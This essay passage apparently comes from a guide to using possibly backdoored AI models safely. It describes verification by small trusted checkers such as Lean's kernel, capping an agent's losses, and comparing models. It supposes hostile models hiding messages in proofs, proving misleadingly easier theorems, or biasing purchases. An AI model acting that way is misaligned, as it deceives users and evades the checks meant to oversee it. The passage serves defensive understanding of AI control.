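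The stakes are usually much lower with a downloaded model, and the user can reduce the loss, *L*. If the machine running the model has no network connection, credentials or private data, most of the remaining loss depends on how people use the answers. A 1 in 100 chance that the model is hostile might be acceptable if the model is suggesting names for a cat, but not if it is writing software for a hospital.

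### Accepting only what a small program can check

A stricter policy is to use only outputs that a small, trusted program can verify. The user then relies on the checker instead of the model, so it matters much less whether the model is hostile. Proof-carrying code applied this idea to ordinary programs, and AI-written mathematics now offers some of the best examples.

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs precisely enough that a computer can check them. Its core, the kernel, is a relatively small program that confirms that every step follows from the rules of logic and the stated assumptions. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A Lean version was ready the next day, and OpenAI published both, according to its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*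 (2026). Earlier that month, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, also with a Lean version, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). That result implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is NP-hard.

Readers can accept these theorems without trusting OpenAI's models, because the kernel would give the same result if the same proofs had come from a model full of backdoors. A hostile model could withhold a proof, but it could not get a false theorem past a correct checker.

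People still have to read the theorem's statement, because a model could prove something easier that looks like the intended result, for example by defining a term in an unusual way or adding an assumption. Checking the statement and its definitions is usually much less work than checking the whole proof. The checker may also have a bug, so it makes sense to check important results with a second checker written by different people. Lean files can also contain code that runs while Lean processes them, so a careful user would process an untrusted file on the isolated machine, then pass only the finished proof to a separate checker.

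This policy can also sharply limit how much information the model can send out. A long proof could contain a hidden message, because most theorems have many proofs. If the user keeps only the checker's verdict and discards the proof, at most one bit per theorem leaves the machine. The eight-label classifier can send up to three bits with each label, and the user has no guarantee that the label is right.

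### Tasks that allow such checking and tasks that do not

The method works best when a solution is hard to find but easy to check. Many useful tasks are not like this.

| Task | What a simple program can confirm | What it cannot confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Every step follows from the assumptions | That the statement means what the user intended |
| Splitting a number into two factors | The factors multiply to give the number | Nothing else is needed |
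| Making a school timetable | No teacher or room has two classes at once | That no better timetable exists |
| Writing a sorting program with a proof | The output is always in order and contains the same items | Anything the specification leaves out |
| Writing an online shop | The shop passes a set of tests | That it is secure in every other situation |
| Giving medical advice | A dose is within a fixed range | That the treatment suits the patient |
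| Managing a company's orders for a year | Each order is within set limits | That the orders as a whole serve the company |

It is easy to get a specification wrong, even for sorting. If it requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. An online shop is much harder to specify because it has to handle payments, refunds, private data and attackers. Without a full specification, the user has another untrusted program and can test it on only some of its possible inputs. However, people and analysis tools can read code, unlike weights. Users can make this easier by asking for short, simple programs, and they can run these with few permissions. AI may also make it easier to prove that software meets a specification, but somebody still has to decide what to specify.

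Advice is harder to check with a small program, because its quality depends on facts about the world that the program does not have. A patient can check it with a doctor, and a researcher can look up the sources a model cites. Users can also compare answers from several models, as NCSC-NZ suggests for finding compromised ones. Agreement between models from unrelated suppliers is some evidence that an answer is sound. It is much weaker evidence if the models were all fine-tuned from the same original, because they may have inherited the same backdoor.

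A checker that approves a long-running agent's actions one at a time can miss harm spread across many of them, such as a purchasing agent's slight bias towards one seller. Limiting the total loss is easier than checking the agent's judgement. If a separate program controls the payments and enforces a cap of $500 a month, the agent cannot spend more than that, whatever its weights contain. Someone still has to check whether the purchases were sensible.
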